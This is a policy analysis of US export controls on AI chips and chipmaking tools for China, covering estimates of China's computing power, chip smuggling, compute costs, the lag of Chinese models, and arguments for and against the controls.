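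The case for relying on chip thresholds is mainly practical. BIS can apply them quickly, they affect relatively few companies, and they restrict the chips that developers want most. China already owns hundreds of DUV scanners, and CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Tighter tool rules may therefore do little in the next few years except antagonise the allies whose help the United States needs, and they would encourage Chinese toolmakers.

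The argument for tool controls is that they affect every chip China will make, whatever its design. Chip thresholds need constant attention because designers find gaps in them, and a president can relax them at any time, as happened with the H200. IFP supports chip controls for the short term but thinks the best long-term policy is to stop China's chip factories from expanding, especially by banning exports of all immersion scanners. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain, according to IO+.

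The estimates for 2026 suggest that each control would be much weaker without the other. Patel and colleagues calculated that if China could get enough HBM for all its advanced logic capacity, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That is about 3.9 million H100 equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's expected output, compared with less than 4% under the existing controls. The scenario is extreme because it leaves no wafers for phones, but it shows that thresholds on imported chips would not prevent China from making slower chips in large numbers.

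Tool controls without chip thresholds would have a similar gap. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs for China, which match Huawei's expected output for the year. If all had arrived, they would have doubled the supply.

Even together, the two controls cannot stop a single large project. The training run of 3 × 10^25 operations described earlier needs 10,000 H100s, or about 12,700 Ascend 910Cs at equal utilisation. That is less than 2% of the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. A run 100 times as large would need about 1.3 million, more than Huawei made that year, leaving none for serving customers.

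## What the record since 2022 shows about effectiveness

Four years after the first thresholds, Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but their best models are only months behind. Supporters of chip controls tend to cite the gap in computing power, while critics tend to cite how close the models are. A threshold could reduce the computing power in China, raise its cost, delay Chinese models or hinder military use, and achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

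### China's share of computing power

Researchers usually count computing power in H100 equivalents, which compare chips by their speed at dense 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides known chip sales among owners, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a separate count based on customs records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares China's estimated supply with its AI industry's estimated needs.

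| Estimate | What it counts | China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones, at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world total |
| Epoch AI, customs records | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including those made there | About 10% of the world total |
| ChinaTalk, supply | Shipments, smuggling, Chinese production and rented Western capacity | 2.7 million H100 equivalents |
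| ChinaTalk, demand | Computing power needed for China's AI workloads | 2.8 million H100 equivalents |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents for smuggled computing power. With legal imports and domestic production included, China's total at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 million, or 8% to 9% of the world's, which is close to the customs figure. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI.

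ChinaTalk's totals are higher at least partly because they include rented capacity. Its two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished, so the close match between their estimates is somewhat reassuring. But the analyst who estimated demand admits that the figure involves a lot of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

By the customs count, the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power, about seven times China's share. In October 2025, IFP cited a fivefold American lead in AI supercomputers. But lists of known clusters probably miss more of China's capacity than of America's. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

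### The cost of computation

Nobody seems to regularly publish prices for AI computing power in China, so the evidence comes from individual projects and deals. The best-documented project is a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it holds Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, uses 170 MW and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 and 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent.

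A B300 at its reported price of $53,000 costs about $23,000 per H100 equivalent. The Huawei site costs 3.4 times as much per H100 equivalent, but that ratio overstates the difference because the B300 price leaves out servers, networking and buildings. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply about 1.1 kW per H100 equivalent, so the Huawei site uses nearly twice as much power for the same peak arithmetic.

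Buyers of smuggled chips also pay more. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. In one case, chips worth $180 million sold for more than $230 million, and in another, chips worth about $50 million sold for more than $103 million. A company with enough money may still prefer a smuggled Nvidia chip to a legal Ascend.

### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, American companies have developed every model at the frontier of this index. Chinese models have matched those scores seven months later on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

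Other measures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This indirectly measures the national gap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months (Edwards and Emberson 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

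The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that they perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates from outside data that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months, and that the gap has narrowed over two years.

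Stanford University's 2026 AI Index goes further, concluding that the US–China performance gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by only 2.7% in March 2026 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a few percentage points on a test can represent several months of progress, and two models that score similarly on common tasks may differ much more on hard ones. According to The Decoder, the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on finding ways to exploit flaws in Chrome.

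All the measures that use months depend on release dates, so they miss models that companies are using only internally. Also, if progress speeds up, a constant lag in months represents a growing difference in capability.

### Military use

Military use is the US government's main stated reason for the controls and the outcome with the least public evidence. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers hid the chips inside much larger contracts and used obscure intermediaries. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.

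The evidence shows that restricted chips reach organisations that worry US officials, but not how those organisations used them or how many they would have bought without the controls. No public study seems to measure whether chip thresholds have delayed a Chinese weapon, surveillance system or military model.

Many military uses, such as recognising objects in images, may need no more than fifty-six chips, which fit in seven servers. Even if a policy kept China from building the largest clusters, it could have little effect on these uses.

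### What Chinese companies say

IFP reports that Chinese technology companies repeatedly name a chip shortage as their greatest obstacle in AI. DeepSeek's founder has blamed limited manufacturing capacity, and its engineers wrote that regulations kept their cluster small. But a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

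Both sides' statements are self-interested. A developer can use a chip shortage to explain a weak model or ask for government help, while Huawei wants customers to believe its chips are good enough. The orders are more convincing evidence of a shortage, because China's largest internet companies would probably not have ordered more than 3 million slower graphics cards if they already had enough computing power.

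### Why the results are hard to attribute

To judge a threshold's effect, one would want to compare China's progress with what would have happened without it. Epoch AI's measure of China's lag starts in 2023, after the first rule, so it cannot be used to compare the lag before and after that rule. Several other things affected Chinese developers at the same time.

**Old and compliant chips.** Chinese companies bought A100s legally before October 2022 and stockpiled chips whenever they expected tighter rules. They then bought A800s and H800s, which matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100. Epoch AI estimates that they spent almost $18 billion on nearly 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement, while IFP estimates that they bought a million. By Epoch AI's count, the H20s have the arithmetic capacity of about 220,000 H100s, which is only about an eighth of China's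 total, but the memory bandwidth of about 1.75 million H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. For one method, it added up alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000, and adjusted for undetected cases. For the other, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which could be from 10% to 80%.

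Quartz reports that the head of BIS contradicted Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Trade figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

**Overseas subsidiaries.** After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's best chips without a licence. BIS issued guidance against this a year later. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) cites one industry source who put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said it could not have shipped them, because a letter from BIS already required it to get a licence.

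Rented capacity is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure is almost half the world's total and surely too high, but even the lower one is about as large as the median estimate for smuggling.

**Better algorithms and copied outputs.** Algorithms kept improving for everyone over the same period. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. That gives it some of the benefit of computation that an American company paid for, so its model can be better than one would expect from its own hardware. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results, which would make sense if a model's everyday abilities are easier to copy than its ability to write cyberattacks.

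A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence of what slower chips can do on their own. Its developer may have trained it on smuggled B200s or on H100s in Malaysia, or used an American model's output as some of the training data. Models whose developers disclose their hardware are more informative, and the best-known argument against the thresholds is based on one of these.

### The argument that thresholds are futile

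Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that better software can overcome any limit based on hardware performance. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model that Tencent said it had trained on H20s. It matched or beat models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 on several tests. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit numbers and software that splits a model's parameters and training records across many chips. *Whack-a-Chip* adds that the H20's large memory makes it easier to fit big models.

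They also checked Tencent's published code for signs of the hardware. The communication software works only with Nvidia chips, the number format requires a chip from 2020 or later, and the networking settings suggest a data-centre chip. But the code does not show whether the chips were H20s or H100s. The claim about H20s therefore depends on Tencent's description, and Tencent had a reason to name a chip it could legally buy.

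Even if Tencent's description is accurate, the example provides little information about cost. *Whack-a-Chip* gives neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. It puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but the H20's 16-bit arithmetic rate is only 15% of the H100's. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters per token. If Tencent trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, the run would have needed about 10,000 H20s for 90 days, compared with 1,500 H100s. Tencent can afford that, so the thresholds did not prevent it from training a model of this size. But the software methods also work on H100s, so they don't remove the sevenfold difference in the number of chips.

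Gupta and colleagues argue more convincingly that efficiency gains make old hardware more useful. If a government wants to deny China a specific capability, such as designing a particular weapon, a fixed threshold will eventually fail because developers will need less and less computation to reach that capability. Efficiency gains are much less of a problem if the aim is to keep American companies ahead, since both sides can use the same software. The researchers suggest that the US government itself train models on restricted hardware to find out what Chinese developers could achieve. That would be useful under either aim.

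### The argument that they raise costs and limit scale

On this view, the thresholds are meant to make computation more expensive and very large projects harder, and were never likely to stop Chinese developers from training good models. The cost figures and the shares of computing power are consistent with this view. China provided about 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, according to IFP, and now has at most about 10% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's counts.

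The difference in scale is especially clear at the largest sites. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre. The Huawei site could still complete the earlier example run of 3 × 10^25 operations in about 11 days if it achieved the same utilisation as the H100s. The limit on scale therefore matters most for much larger runs and for serving models to hundreds of millions of users.

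Money, rather than the controls, could explain much of the gap. American cloud companies have increased their spending enormously, so China's share would probably have fallen even without controls. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But a shortage of chips may also hold down revenue, because it limits how many paying customers a company can serve.

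A more serious objection is that the thresholds have had a much weaker effect on models than on hardware. The computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a sevenfold disadvantage would put Chinese models about 17 months behind if capability depended on computation alone. The actual lag averages seven months. Chinese companies may be making up the difference with distillation, rented chips or good engineering, or by devoting more of their computing power to training.

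This argument also gives chip thresholds credit that partly belongs to the controls on tools and memory.

### The argument that they speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang and the officials who favour sales argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Huang said in 2026 that US export policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware. The site also reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market.

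There is some evidence that export restrictions have helped Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by peak arithmetic performance, and attributed this to the interruption in Nvidia's exports after the H20 restrictions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to support training. With more customers, Huawei also has more people finding faults in its software, which helps it fix them faster than spending alone would.

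The usual reply is that Huawei is short of supply, not demand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations seems to exaggerate the gap when it argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's estimate, that increase would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The basic point still holds, because no forecast has Huawei growing anywhere near that fast. One of its main hopes for faster chips is to stack layers of logic vertically, and Epoch AI does not expect the first Ascend chip of that kind until 2030.

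The Council on Foreign Relations also estimates that 3 million H200s exported in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have more than doubled the 1.9 million H100 equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Restricting sales is therefore fairly certain to help a government slow Chinese AI over the next few years, though it carries a less certain disadvantage later.

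Tang and Tran found in February that the H200 rule of January 2026, which allowed sales to China, did not appear to be altering China's push for its own chips. Chinese officials reportedly made some import approvals conditional on buying domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio, and Tang and Tran think imports may just be a stopgap while Chinese production grows. This is only a partial test of whether sales would slow China's efforts, because Chinese companies had already learned from three years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, which suggests that companies would be happy to remain dependent even if their government does not want them to.

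It is too early to settle this dispute. If the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking, most of the effect would appear after 2026.

### The argument that the lines were loose and late

In September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were failing because BIS had set them badly. They pointed out that a company could legally have sold China a chip with ten times the H100's arithmetic speed and 500 GB/s of bandwidth. They also wrote that SMIC was buying tools for older processes and using them to make 7-nanometre chips.

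BIS removed the interconnect criterion a month later, which suggests that it agreed with at least part of the criticism. Later gaps also stayed open for a year or more:

| Gap | When it was open | What passed through it |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | November 2022 to November 2023 | Hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2023, according to Patel and colleagues |
| Memory for AI chips | October 2022 to December 2024 | 7 million stacks from Samsung in the last month alone |
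| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | Nearly 1.5 million chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate |
| Overseas subsidiaries | May 2025 to May 2026 | Possibly hundreds of thousands of chips |

Delay matters because closing a gap in the rules does not remove the chips already bought, as with DeepSeek's H800s. The 2026 guidance on subsidiaries likewise did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

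Some of the 2023 predictions were too pessimistic about the controls, though. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month, enough for more than 10 million H100-sized dies a year even if half were defective. Total Chinese capacity may have reached that level in 2025, but Huawei made only about 800,000 AI chips that year. By then Patel and colleagues considered memory the main bottleneck. BIS had restricted memory in December 2024, so the later tightening probably had an effect.

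Stricter thresholds also push buyers towards smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 169,000 chips into China in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, when the H20 restrictions gave buyers another reason to buy illegally. The estimated computing power of these chips rose faster, tripling from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents, because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s. Smuggling a fast chip carries much the same risk as smuggling a slow one, so illegal buyers have little reason to settle for the slower chips that thresholds leave legal.

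CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably enough to undermine the controls significantly. If so, better thresholds in 2022 would have kept several hundred thousand H800s and A800s out of China, but some of their buyers would have obtained smuggled H100s instead. Estimates of smuggling in 2025 suggest how many might have succeeded. Smuggled chips that year provided more than twice the arithmetic capacity of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in April, but less than a sixth that of 3 million H200s.
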